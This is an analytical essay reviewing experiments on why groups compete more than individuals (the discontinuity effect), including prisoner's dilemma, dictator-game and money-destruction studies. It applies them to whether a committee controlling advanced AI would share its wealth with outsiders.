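# Groups, Individuals and Generosity: Would Collective Control of Advanced AI Lead to More Sharing with Outsiders?

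## What is the difference between individuals and groups, and why might it matter for AI?

If a few people come to control very productive AI, they may decide together what to do with the proceeds, as a board or a cabinet does, or one of them may decide alone. The difference matters because everyone else would depend on what the people in control chose to share, and one arrangement may make sharing more likely. In social psychology experiments, groups dealing with other groups tend to compete more than individuals dealing with other individuals, even when each person has the same amount at stake. Psychologists call this the interindividual-intergroup discontinuity effect, or the discontinuity effect for short. It gives some reason to doubt that a committee would share more, as many people would expect because its members can restrain one another. In most of the experiments, though, each side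 can harm the other, whereas a secure owner of the most productive technology in the world would not face anyone able to do so.

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours argues in *Extreme power concentration* that AI could help a few people gain control by replacing human workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an undertaking has to persuade those people that the work is at least acceptable, but a workforce of AI systems would remove that need. It would also move income from workers to the owners of capital, and a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose one selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a more abrupt route, in which a small group or even one person uses advanced AI to seize a state. None of this is certain, and 80,000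 Hours lists several ways power might stay spread out. But if power did become this concentrated, most people could be well off only "if the powerful chose to allow it".

A collective controller is a board, party, government or coalition of states whose members jointly decide how to use advanced AI and its proceeds. A controller can be collective only on paper. In a scenario invented by 80,000 Hours, the US government merges the country's AI projects under an Oversight Council of officials and executives, and one company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers, and over time it and another company get their way without having to outvote anybody. The ingroup is whoever the decision-makers belong to or answer to, and outsiders are everyone else the decision affects. The outsiders are nearly everyone on Earth for a company's board, and mostly foreigners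 for an elected government.

Generous sharing means giving outsiders a substantial part of AI-produced wealth when nothing forces the controller to do so. This excludes wages for workers the controller needs and payments to rivals who could otherwise do damage. "Substantial" is vaguer, which is a problem because a very small fraction of a very large fortune might still make a great many people rich.

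### The prisoner's dilemma

Psychologists mostly study competition between groups with mixed-motive games, in which each side has reasons both to cooperate with the other and to exploit it. The standard one is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side picks a cooperative or a competitive option without knowing what the other will pick, and the two choices together fix what both earn. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, used these payoffs:

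| | B cooperates | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| A competes | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

If B cooperates, A gets 60 points by cooperating and 80 by competing. If B competes, A gets 20 by cooperating and 40 by competing. A therefore gets 20 more points by competing whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. If both sides follow this reasoning, they get 40 each when they could have had 60 each by cooperating. They end up worse off because each side gains 20 points by competing but loses 40 when the other side competes.

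A might choose to compete out of greed or out of fear. If the motive is greed, A expects B to cooperate and would rather have 80 than 60. If it is fear, A expects B to compete and does not want to be left with 20. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, defines greed as the payoff for exploiting a cooperator minus the payoff for mutual cooperation, which here is 80 − 60 = 20. It defines fear as the payoff for mutual competition minus the payoff for cooperating alone, which here is 40 − 20 = 20. The two are equal in this table, and an observer cannot tell from the choice alone which one motivated the player. Wildschut and Insko therefore also had participants rate their reasons, which ranged from wanting to earn more than the other side to not trusting it.

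The subtractions describe the table, not anyone's state of mind. If individuals and groups face the same table, they have the same incentives, so any difference in how they behave must come from something else, such as how much they distrust the other side or how much they want to beat it.

Wanting to beat the other side, which psychologists call seeking relative gain, is different from wanting to do well. In the table, competing serves this motive because a side that competes finishes either 60 points ahead or level, while a side that cooperates finishes either level or 60 points behind. A player who cared only about winning would compete every time, even if the points were worthless. The distinction could matter a great deal for AI, because enough abundance might satisfy people who want to do well, but it can't let everyone come first.

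### Groups against groups

The discontinuity effect is the finding that interactions between groups are more competitive than interactions between individuals in the same situation. To test for it, a researcher gives the same table of payoffs to pairs of individuals and pairs of groups, and compares how often individuals and groups compete. In Wildschut and Insko's version, each member of a group received the points shown in the table, so belonging to a group didn't change how much anyone could gain. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, found that groups were generally more competitive across 130 such comparisons. The name comes from the psychologist John Thibaut, and refers to the break between the hostility common between groups and the friendly dispositions of their members.

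The research compares groups facing groups with individuals facing individuals, so both sides change at once. It does not directly show how a group treats a lone person or a scattered, unorganised population. Outsiders to an AI controller might well be such a population.

People suspected that groups behave worse than individuals long before anyone ran an experiment. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr wrote in 1941 that a group is more selfish and hypocritical than a single person and "more ruthless" in going after what it wants. He thought responsible statesmen felt the strain most, because their consciences had to cope with both ordinary morality and the accepted habits of politics. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) traces the idea back to Plato's *Republic*, where Polemarchus defends the maxim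 that justice means doing good to friends and evil to enemies. The paper also quotes Gustave Le Bon, whose 1895 book on crowds described them as too impulsive to be reliably moral but capable of great devotion and self-sacrifice. This is compatible with Niebuhr's view, because members can give up a good deal for their group while the group is ruthless towards everyone else.

### The dictator game

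In the dictator game, one side receives a sum of money, say $10, and decides how to split it with the other. The other side must accept what it gets, even if that is nothing.

The ultimatum game is almost the same as the dictator game, except that the recipient can refuse the offer, in which case both sides get nothing. Someone who proposes to keep $8 and give $2 is therefore taking a risk, and might offer more out of prudence. A dictator takes no risk, so fear is not a motive. *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*, a study of how people judge those who punish non-cooperators, notes that the recipient in the dictator game has no chance to cooperate or to exploit anyone, which leaves greed as the only motive for keeping the money. "Greed" is a slightly unfair word for a group, because a member who votes to give nothing away may feel loyal to colleagues rather than greedy,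 though the recipient still gets nothing.

Whether cooperation can increase the total payoff also matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides earn 120 points between them if both cooperate, 100 if one exploits the other and 80 if both compete, so a patient egoist who expects to meet the other side again can have a reason to cooperate. In the dictator game, the total is $10 however the dictator divides it, so the dictator loses every dollar they give away.

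This is a reason to be careful about applying results from one game to the other. Wildschut and colleagues describe earlier work by John Schopler and others, who found that the discontinuity effect arises when mutual cooperation benefits both sides and competition benefits one at the other's expense. Schopler's team saw no reason to expect the effect when one side's gain is the other's loss, because then no choice is good for both sides, whether they are groups or individuals. Their argument was about bargaining, and a dictator does not bargain, but it is enough to show that a large effect in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't guarantee any effect in the dictator game. Individual dictators commonly give something, and experiments with groups as dictators have had differing results.

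### Which game is the sharing of AI wealth?

The discontinuity effect applies most directly to AI while rivals remain. Two companies or two states can each hold back or press ahead. Each would like to win outright and worries that holding back would only let the other win, so both have reason to compete out of greed and fear, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The match is still rough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by competing even when the other competes too. If an all-out race risked disaster for both sides, a player might do better by giving way, and the table would need different numbers.

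Once one controller is secure, the situation is much closer to a dictator game. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this change by imagining that the United States and China agree, before either has superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both have a selfish reason to sign. A guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is the same average share as a 20% chance of getting everything, but the guarantee is worth more to anyone who would rather not risk ending up with nothing. After the race, the winner no longer has this reason to agree. Sharing under a binding treaty would not be generous sharing as defined above, because the treaty compels it. Outsiders might prefer it for that reason, since without such a treaty they would depend on the winner's goodwill.

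This argument depends heavily on the controller being secure. A dictator in a laboratory game doesn't have to worry that the recipient will use the $5 against them. A controller who shares wealth may be equipping a future rival, and the risk is greater if they share the AI itself. As long as that risk exists, the controller will still have some fear.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence), by Seth Herd, argues that rule by one person whose power is secure would probably turn out well, and puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%. Herd thinks rivalry makes people worse, and that absolute power would make it easy to be generous. Most people give little to strangers, but few give nothing, and a ruler with a loyal superintelligence could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing. The evidence for this is thin. Herd's main historical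 case is Russian serfdom, where some of the worst abuses seem to have come from nobles facing financial ruin, and Herd says all of that history came from asking AI models. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* includes an objection from cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer who debates Herd, that most rulers would never think to ask their AI for moral growth. 80,000 Hours is even more pessimistic, arguing that secure rulers would have nothing to lose by dropping other people's interests whenever these became inconvenient.

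In terms of the two games, Herd is betting that fear and scarcity cause most of the harm, and that people free of both turn out fairly kind. The experiments can test a small part of this, because psychologists try to measure fear and greed separately. Security should make groups less competitive if they compete mainly because they distrust the other side, but it may do very little if they compete because they want to come out ahead.

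Herd also thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one ruler, because roughly averaging the members' wishes would stop a single horrible person from getting their way. This is sensible as a point about extremes, but it assumes that a group wants roughly the average of what its members want. The discontinuity effect gives a reason to doubt that, because in those experiments people from the same pool choose differently when they belong to a group.

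## How reliable is the finding that groups compete more than individuals?

Groups competed more than individuals in most of the laboratory comparisons psychologists have published, and the effect has appeared in several countries and with several kinds of task. It is much less clear how well the finding applies to people who know each other, have a great deal at stake and have months to think. In the largest recent experiments, with more than ten thousand participants, people who could hide inside a group were nastier than people deciding alone, but university students who had to talk and reach a joint decision were not.

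### The classic experiment

Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues, who did most of the early work, used a suite in which separate "home" rooms opened onto a central one. Takemura and Yuki, in *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?*, followed the procedure of a 1990 experiment by Insko's team step by step. Students drew slips of paper that assigned them at random to one of two rooms, with either one student or three in each. After instructions, a quiz and a practice round, they had 20 seconds to study a table of payoffs, and groups could talk among themselves as they did so. Then each individual, or one representative from each group, had 15 seconds at a conversation table to discuss the choice with the other side. Nothing they said was binding. Back in their rooms, they had 20 seconds to write down a decision, which groups had to reach by consensus. The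 experimenter collected the decisions, told both sides what they had earned and gave them a new payoff table.

They did this ten times, but nobody knew that the tenth round was the last, because the experimenter had said there would be more than ten. The instructions did not contain the words "competition" or "cooperation", and the groups were called Group A and Group B rather than teams. In the table with the largest sums, a group got 123 yen if it cooperated while the other side competed, 246 if both competed, 369 if both cooperated, and 492 if it competed while the other side cooperated. Individuals played for a third of these sums, so each person had the same amount at stake in both conditions. The most anyone could earn in a round was about $1.30.

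In the 1990 experiment, individuals cooperated 95% of the time and groups 49%. Takemura and Yuki list eleven other comparisons by Insko and his colleagues, from nine experiments. Groups competed more in all eleven, by 19 to 47 percentage points. On average, individuals competed 15% of the time and groups 51%, so groups still cooperated about half the time. Individuals rarely competed, even though they were dealing with strangers and could have earned more in any given round by competing.

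### What makes the gap larger or smaller

In a 2003 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), Wildschut and colleagues identified four features of the experiments that predicted how much more groups competed than individuals. Each did so independently of the other three.

The size of the gap varied partly with how the opponent behaved. In some experiments, the experimenter decides in advance how the opponent will play. The gap was smaller when the opponent reciprocated than when it always cooperated or chose freely. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier suggest why. Over ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates, a player earns 800 points by competing every time (80 a round) and 600 by cooperating (60 a round). Against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the player's last move, competing every time earns 80 once and 40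 nine times, or 440, while cooperating still earns 600, so a greedy group has a reason to cooperate only against this second opponent.

The gap was also larger when the members of a group made one decision together than when each decided separately. Insko, Hoyle and colleagues (1988), in *Individual-group discontinuity*, studied what it takes for three people, each dealing with someone from another set of three, to become as competitive as a real group, and examined the role of a consensus rule. Like a consensus rule, a majority vote ties members' choices together. This distinction could matter for AI wealth, because a board that votes on one policy for everything it controls makes a group decision, while shareholders who each decide what to do with their own dividends do not.

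The gap was larger when the two sides could communicate freely. Talking seems to help people cooperate, but it helps individuals more than groups. Two individuals can agree to cooperate and then believe each other, while groups are warier of such promises and more willing to take advantage of them. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1994), in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that people made more remarks expressing fear and greed in discussions between groups than between individuals.

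Finally, the gap was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, that is, when what was good for one side tended to be bad for the other. If players earned 75 points for mutual cooperation instead of 60, the conflict would be milder, because a player would gain only 5 points by exploiting a cooperator. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001) varied the severity directly in *When groups are more competitive than individuals*. As the conflict became more severe, individuals did not compete more, but groups did, and groups of women changed more than groups of men.

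Schopler's team expected no gap between groups and individuals in the extreme case where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but there may be one even then. In their 2015 paper on accountability, Wildschut and colleagues cite a negotiation experiment in which groups competed more than individuals even though the two sides were bargaining over a fixed total.

### Being in a group and facing one

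The usual experiment compares groups facing groups with individuals facing individuals, so it can't show whether people compete more because they are in a group or because they are facing one. Several experiments have tried to separate the two explanations.

*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* reports an experiment in which sets of three people played against what they believed was another set of three. Depending on the condition, a majority vote bound both sets, only the participants' own set, only the other set, or neither. Acting as a group and interacting with a group both contributed to competition. Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, also found support for both, but their evidence was stronger for the effect of being in a group. This suggests that a powerful committee may compete even with outsiders who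 pose no threat as a group.

Cooperation can also fall when only one side is a group. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, McGlynn and Harding (2009) had 487 students play ten rounds, with individuals facing either another individual or a group of two to eight people. Two individuals cooperated more than an individual and a group did, and the size of the group made no difference. If that holds elsewhere, two people who share control would behave like a larger group, and adding a few more board members wouldn't change much.

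### Other tasks and other countries

The gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals may depend on the use of payoff tables, which few people meet in ordinary life. To test this, Schopler and colleagues replaced the table with a task in which participants made and exchanged origami, under rules that gave them the same reasons to cooperate or compete. The gap did not differ significantly from the one they found with a table alone. In the 1994 experiments, Insko and colleagues also found as large a gap with three players as with two, which is relevant to a world in which several companies or states are developing advanced AI.

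In *Memory for and experience of differential competitive behavior of individuals and groups*, Pemberton, Insko and Schopler (1996) studied encounters outside the laboratory. In two of their studies, people remembered past encounters between groups as more competitive than those between individuals. Memory alone could easily produce this result, since people expect groups to be hostile and may recall examples that fit. In the other two studies, participants recorded encounters as they happened, in one case for seven days, and the difference remained.

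The diaries help with the problem of memory, but the encounters they record were not randomly assigned. Two sports teams meet because they have a match to play, while two friends may meet because they enjoy each other's company. A diary could therefore show more competition between groups even if groups and individuals behaved identically in the same situations. The laboratory experiments are much better evidence that being in a group causes the difference, and the diaries mainly show that people come across the same pattern in their own lives.

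Most of the research comes from the United States. One comparison with the Netherlands found no cultural difference, but as Takemura and Yuki point out, the Dutch are also highly individualistic. In Japan, groups competed 50% of the time and individuals 26%, a smaller gap than in most of the American experiments. The gap should have been larger if, as a traditional view in psychology holds, Japanese people are more devoted to their groups and more distrustful of outsiders.

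Japanese groups were almost exactly as competitive as American groups on average, but Japanese individuals competed more than the American average of 15%. Takemura and Yuki think these individuals were probably more distrustful of a total stranger, not greedier. The size of the discontinuity effect depends as much on how individuals treat each other as on how groups do, so a ruler who distrusted everyone might be no more cooperative than a committee.

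### Paying to destroy someone else's money

A group that competes in the prisoner's dilemma gains money and costs the other side money, so we can't tell from its choice whether it wanted to get richer or to do harm. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) used a task that separates the two motives. Two players receive €10 each, and each can pay €0.50 to destroy €5 of the other's money. Someone who only wants money will never do this. The study mainly examined what participants would do if they knew that the other player had chosen not to destroy anything. Destroying money in that case could not be revenge or self-defence, and it could not come from a dislike of inequality, because it turns an equal split into €9.50 against €5.

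The choice could, however, come from wanting to win. A player who pays gives up 50 cents but finishes €4.50 ahead. Bauer and colleagues call the choice nasty or destructive, and note that other researchers call such behaviour spiteful or aggressively competitive. The label may not matter much for the question of AI wealth, because abundance would remove neither malice nor the wish to have more than others.

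The first of the three main experiments took place in 2019 with 795 Slovak university students. Some decided alone. Others belonged to groups of three strangers from different sessions who would never meet or learn each other's choices. The experimenters picked one member's decision at random and applied it to the whole group. In a third condition, the members sat next to each other and knew that the others would see their choices. Afterwards, the experimenters surprised all the students by having them make the decisions again in groups of three, with four minutes to talk and agree on a joint answer.

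Two further experiments compared only the lone and hidden conditions, but they used samples chosen to represent Slovak adults, with 4,243 people in 2019 and 3,349 in 2022. The sums were smaller, and participants could pay €0.20 to destroy €1. In 2022 they could also pay €0.20 to give the other person an extra €1, and that person could do nothing to them.

| Share choosing to destroy | Alone | Hidden in a group | Seen by the group | Joint decision |
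|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2019 | 4% | 13% | 7% | 2% |
| Adults, 2019 | 13% | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Adults, 2022, with an option to help | 3.3% | 5.2% | not tested | not tested |

Being hidden in a group made people more destructive in all three experiments. In the 2019 sample of adults, Bauer and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in 23 of the 26 subgroups they formed by age, education, income, size of town and political preference. Because of a misunderstanding, the survey company for that experiment filled the two conditions by separate quotas instead of assigning people at random. This flaw is probably not serious, because the two sets of people looked alike on all 33 recorded characteristics and the randomised experiments gave similar results.

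Of the three experiments, the 2022 one most resembles the relationship between a secure AI controller and the people who depend on it, because the other person is powerless and generosity is an option. Its results are also the weakest. The increase in destruction, from 3.3% to 5.2%, is of borderline statistical significance. The share who paid to help fell from 14.7% to 12.3%, which could easily be chance. Half the participants faced a version in which harming and helping were free, and for them being in a group made no significant difference. In all three experiments, the great majority of people in every condition destroyed nothing.

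Bauer and colleagues think people behave worse in a hidden group because it gives them cover. When nobody can tell whose choice caused the harm, people feel less responsible and find it easier to keep a good opinion of themselves. They reached this view partly by elimination:

- Participants weren't positioning themselves for a group discussion, because the discussion came as a surprise in the student experiment and never took place in the adult ones.
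- They weren't trying to please nasty colleagues. In the hidden groups, 46% of students expected both of the other members to be non-destructive, and only 7% expected both to be destructive.
- Loyalty to the group against outsiders doesn't fit well, because students destroyed more in the anonymous groups than in the groups whose members sat together.
- People in groups weren't simply keener to do something rather than nothing. When they could change the colour of an emoticon, with no effect on anyone else, they were no more likely to do so than people deciding alone.

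This argument is reasonable but indirect, because the researchers inferred people's feelings of responsibility from their choices. They had previously favored a different explanation. In a column for the economics website VoxEU about earlier experiments with 630 Slovak and 1,679 Ugandan adolescents, they said that diffusion of responsibility could not explain the results and suggested that people in groups are more aggressively competitive. The later experiments isolated the effect of anonymity better, so the newer interpretation deserves more weight, though perhaps not complete confidence.

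The result for joint decisions matters most for a board or cabinet, because such bodies usually talk before they act. After a discussion, 2% of the student groups chose to destroy. This is not reliably lower than the 4% for individuals, but it is far below the 13% for hidden members. Part of the drop occurs because a minority who want to destroy will lose most votes. Persuasion seems to explain some of the rest. Of the few groups whose middle member had originally wanted to destroy, 89% chose not to.

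However, discussion also made the students more exploitative. In a prisoner's dilemma, they could take €4 from the other side to gain €2. Against a cooperative opponent, 46% of students in hidden groups took the money, and this rose to 55% when groups decided jointly. After talking, more than twice as many groups switched to taking the money as switched to leaving it. Deliberation moved the students towards whatever paid best, whether that meant exploiting the other side or avoiding expensive spite. A committee like this would be unlikely to give up its AI wealth to hurt anyone, but it might well choose not to share it.

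The reassuring result, that students behaved better when they decided together, comes from only one sample. The students also always made the joint decision last, so they may have behaved better because they had already thought about the task. Among the adolescents, groups that decided together were more destructive than individuals. Adolescents who decided alone were also far more destructive than students who did, at 29% in Slovakia and 44% in Uganda, so perhaps each group had fewer reasonable people to talk the others out of being destructive.

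### Small samples, small sums and new groups

Experiments on groups need many participants for each observation. Takemura and Yuki recruited 160 students, but because the two sides in a session influence each other, they had to treat each session as a single observation, which left 18 observations for groups and 26 for individuals. Based on their published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between groups and individuals is roughly 8 to 40 percentage points, so the effect could be modest or very large. Only two of the group sessions consisted of women, which is far too few to compare the sexes.

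Small samples cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced a gap in the same direction in all eleven American comparisons. But if researchers were more likely to publish striking results, the average of 35 points is probably too high. The large sample of Slovak adults, who also played a prisoner's dilemma, offers some sign of a smaller effect. Against a cooperative opponent, 23% of those deciding alone chose to compete, compared with 34% of those hidden in a group, a gap of 11 points. This isn't a fair test of the classic result, because talking to the other side and deciding jointly both tend to widen the gap, and these adults did neither.

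Wildschut and Insko published the newest replication in March 2025 as part of a study of unequal power. Groups again competed more, but the experiment adds less than its date suggests. The 398 participants were undergraduates with an average age of 19, and 324 of them were women. The experiment also did not form real groups. Each participant was told that a majority vote among about ten people would decide, then chose alone, and the experimenter never counted the votes. Wildschut and Insko did not preregister the experiment, which would have meant publicly committing to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They explain that they finished it before preregistration became common practice in social psychology, so the experiment is older than its publication date. A large preregistered version of the face-to-face procedure would be more informative.

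The effect can also weaken when members barely act as a group. In the 2015 accountability experiment, Wildschut and colleagues had members choose individually and told some that their choices would stay private. These members competed 26% of the time, compared with 17% for individuals in the same position, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The stakes were tiny compared with those of advanced AI. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1991) acknowledged that the six earlier studies had mostly used one standard format, and they ran three more that varied the size of the payoffs, among other things. In the two that Takemura and Yuki list, groups still competed more than individuals, by 35 and 20 points. But no experiment can raise the payoffs from a few dollars to a few trillion, and people might be more or less generous with a fortune than with $1.30.

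The standard laboratory experiments also let each side see exactly what the other did, whereas governments and companies often misread each other and sometimes do damage by accident. Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and De Cremer introduced such errors in *Coping with noise in social dilemmas* and found that people representing groups coped worse than individuals, because they trusted the other side's intentions less. In this respect, the standard experiments may understate how badly groups get along.

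The hardest limitation to overcome is that most of these groups had existed for only a few minutes. Their members were usually strangers who would never see each other or the other side again. Takemura and Yuki wondered whether the result would hold among friends, or among people who had a chance to socialise before playing. A company's directors may have worked together for years and meet the same outsiders repeatedly. Long acquaintance could make them more loyal to each other and harder on everyone else. It could also make a director confident enough to object when colleagues propose something shabby, which is hard to do in 20 seconds among strangers.

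## Why do people compete more when they decide as a group?

Wildschut and Insko list five psychological explanations for the discontinuity effect. Groups may distrust each other more than individuals do. Members may encourage each other to be selfish. The group may hide who was responsible. Members may feel obliged to favour their own side, or they may excuse their own greed as loyalty to each other. Economists have added a sixth possibility, that groups are better than individuals at working out which choices benefit them most. More than one of these can be true, but they have different implications for AI. Distrust should fade once a group controlling AI is secure, but its members would still want to please their colleagues even if no rivals remained.

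### Distrust of the other side

If people think groups are greedier than individuals, groups will compete with each other out of caution, even if no member wants to exploit anyone.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In a trust game, one side decides how much of its money to send to the other, the experimenter multiplies the amount (often by three), and the recipient decides how much to send back. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews an experiment in which groups of three sent less than individuals did and expected less in return. But senders gave about as much to a group as to a lone recipient, which we wouldn't expect if people distrust groups in particular. Perhaps people instead become warier of everyone when they are in a group.

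A cleverer test changes the payoffs so that only one motive for competing remains. One version, the game of Chicken, gives each side 10 points for mutual competition instead of the 40 in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. A fearful player would then cooperate, because 20 points are better than 10, and only a greedy one would compete. Another version, the Stag Hunt, keeps the 40 points for mutual competition but gives 50 instead of 80 for exploiting a cooperator. A greedy player would then cooperate to get 60, and only a fearful one would compete. Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment by Garza, Becker and Kugler that used both games. Groups competed more than individuals in each, by similar amounts, and the gap was significantly larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives operate. So fear and greed each seem able to produce some of the effect.

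Distrust is probably the weaker of the two explanations. Before Wildschut and Insko's participants chose, they rated the other side on nine scales, such as honest to dishonest. When both sides had equal power, people in groups expected no worse of their opponents than individuals did (an average of 3.27 versus 3.38, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher is more negative). Yet 69% of people in groups competed, compared with 43% of individuals.

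Participants then rated their reasons, also from 1 to 7. With equal power, distrust scored 0.32 points higher in groups than among individuals. Wanting to earn as much as possible scored 0.83 points higher, and wanting to earn more than the other side 0.96 points higher. People don't always know or admit their motives. But distrust is a more flattering reason than greed, so if participants answered dishonestly, they probably overstated distrust. The larger increase in greed is some evidence against Seth Herd's argument that security makes rulers kinder, at least when a committee rules.

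### Encouragement from other members

When a group is deciding, one member can suggest exploiting a stranger and another can agree, which may make it seem normal. A person deciding alone has no one to agree with them. Wildschut and colleagues cite an experiment by Morgan and Tindale in which members of three-person groups each made a choice in the prisoner's dilemma, then discussed it until they agreed. When two members wanted to compete and one wanted to cooperate, the group competed 91% of the time. When two wanted to cooperate and one wanted to compete, the group cooperated only 48% of the time. A lone competitor therefore prevailed far more often than a lone cooperator.

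This asymmetry can make a group more competitive than its members. Suppose 30% of people privately want to compete, and everyone is randomly assigned to a group of three. If the groups decided by majority vote, about 22% of them would compete, compared with 30% of individuals. If members who disagreed with the other two were as persuasive as in Morgan and Tindale's experiment, and unanimous groups did what everybody wanted, about 43% of the groups would compete.

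Robert and Carnevale found something similar in the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse an offer. According to Kugler and colleagues' account of Robert and Carnevale's study, the most competitive member of each group had the most influence on the group's offer. Members still made low offers when they later played alone, which suggests that they hadn't simply been outvoted. The discussion seems to have changed their minds, either about what they wanted or about how little a recipient would accept.

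People compete more in groups even when nobody encourages them. Wildschut and Insko's participants did so without ever speaking to the other members of their supposed groups. They might have imagined that the others would approve, but if imagined encouragement counts, it becomes hard to tell whether people compete because of encouragement or because they follow a norm of favouring their own side. Discussion probably makes the effect larger without being necessary for it.

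### Hiding in the group

Someone cheated by another individual knows whom to blame, but someone cheated by a group may not know which member proposed it or who voted for it. Kugler and colleagues call this a "shield of anonymity", and a majority vote strengthens it by combining the members' choices into a single decision that nobody can trace to any one of them. The Slovak experiments described earlier support this idea, because students destroyed more of other people's money when they were hidden in a group than when their group could see them.

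In a 2015 experiment, Wildschut and colleagues found that people competed more in a situation very close to having to answer for their choices. If people compete because they are anonymous, they should have competed less.

The researchers recruited 236 female students at the University of Southampton and seated them in six cubicles, three on each side of a laboratory. In the group condition, they told the three women on each side that they were a group and would share their earnings equally. In the individual condition, the women sat in the same places, but each kept her own earnings, and the other two on her side were just fellow participants.

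Each woman played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the person in the opposite cubicle. She had a minute to think, a minute to talk to her opponent over a video link, and a minute to write down her decision. The researchers told some of the women that they would meet the other two on their side afterwards to discuss what each had chosen. They told the rest that everyone would leave separately and that their choices would stay anonymous. The discussion never took place, and everyone received £1 whatever they chose.

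| | Expected to discuss the choice with own side | Choice stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Competed, groups | 50% | 26% |
| Competed, individuals | 14% | 17% |
| Thought their own side wanted them to compete, groups | 55% | 50% |
| Thought their own side wanted them to compete, individuals | 14% | 22% |

The discontinuity effect was 36 percentage points when the women expected a discussion. When their choices were private, it was 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Expecting a discussion nearly doubled competition in the groups but did not significantly change it among individuals.

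This counts against the anonymity explanation. Women in groups whose choices stayed private from their colleagues competed about half as often as women who had to face their colleagues afterward. So something other than the chance to hide from their own group made the accountable women compete.

Whether the other side can identify them could still affect how much people compete. In all four conditions, each woman had seen and spoken to the person she might exploit, so the experiment did not test what happens when victims can't tell who harmed them. Wildschut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which individuals competed less if they expected to meet the people they were dealing with. A board that had to explain itself to outsiders might therefore behave differently from one that explained itself only to shareholders.

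### Favouring one's own side

Wildschut and colleagues think the women were following a norm. People generally approve of fairness and returning favours between individuals, but when groups deal with each other, they expect members to look after their own side, even at the expense of outsiders. Accountability to the ingroup, which means expecting to answer to one's own group for a decision, gives members a reason to follow the norm.

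The lower half of the table supports this. Women in groups were much more likely than individuals to think that the others on their side wanted them to compete, whether or not their choices were private. But this belief was closely linked to competing only when they expected a discussion. They seem to have believed much the same thing about their colleagues' wishes in both cases, but acted on it mainly when those colleagues would find out.

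They may also have been wrong about their colleagues. Half of the women whose choices were private thought the other members wanted them to compete, but only 26% competed themselves. If private choices roughly reflect what people want, many women were trying to satisfy a wish their colleagues didn't have. Private choices are an imperfect guide, though, because a woman might cooperate with a clear conscience while hoping that the others would bring in more money. Still, a committee could easily be harsher than most of its members would like if each of them overestimated how harsh the others were.

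The experiment has some weaknesses. Its most important result, that accountability enlarged the gap between groups and individuals, only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The result linking accountability to the perceived norm was even closer to the threshold (p = 0.049). The women also reported what they thought their colleagues wanted after making their choices, so some of them may have been justifying those choices. And one decision by each of 236 female students in England is limited evidence.

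Other experiments have had similar results. Wildschut, Insko and Gaertner found in 2002 that group members competed more when they expected to discuss their decisions with their group than when they expected to leave separately. Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007), in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, found that leaders who made decisions for a group and had to answer to it were more competitive than individuals. Research on bargaining has likewise found that representatives who are accountable to the people they represent make fewer concessions, use more aggressive tactics and are less likely to reach a deal.

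Accountability pushes people toward what their group approves of, so it doesn't always make them more competitive. Wildschut and colleagues cite a study of negotiators by Gelfand and Realo, in which accountability increased competition among people who scored low on collectivism (the tendency to see oneself as part of a group) but increased cooperation among people who scored high. This may also explain why the Slovak students were less destructive when their group could see them. Competing in the prisoner's dilemma earned money for the group, but paying to destroy a stranger's money did nothing for the other members, so a student had no reason to think they would approve.

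A collective controller's generosity therefore depends a great deal on what the ingroup wants. If a company's shareholders expected it to give away much of its AI wealth, accountability to them could make the directors more generous. But the directors might assume that the shareholders wanted everything for themselves, as the women in the experiment may have assumed about their own groups.

### Excusing selfishness as loyalty

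A person who takes advantage of a stranger can feel better about it if colleagues benefit too. This explanation is easily confused with the norm of favouring one's own side, under which people compete because others expect them to. Here, the person wants the money anyway and uses loyalty to the group as an excuse for taking it.

Such an excuse should work even in private, since people make it to themselves. In the 2015 experiment, the women in groups always shared their earnings, so each could tell herself that she was competing for the other two. But when nobody else would learn their choices, they were not significantly more competitive than individuals. The excuse may have had some effect, but on its own that effect cannot have been very large.

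Some people are more prone to guilt than others, and would feel worse if, for example, a colleague took the blame for their mistake. Wildschut and Insko report that these people compete less than others when they deal with someone as individuals, but more than others when they act for a group and something draws attention to their concern for its members.

The more natural interpretation of this result is that guilt-prone people care about their colleagues and would feel guilty about letting them down. They are unlikely to be using loyalty as an excuse. Similarly, a conscientious director might give generously from her own salary but think it wrong to give away shareholders' money. If this interpretation is right, choosing decent people to control AI might help outsiders less than one would hope, and could even hurt them.

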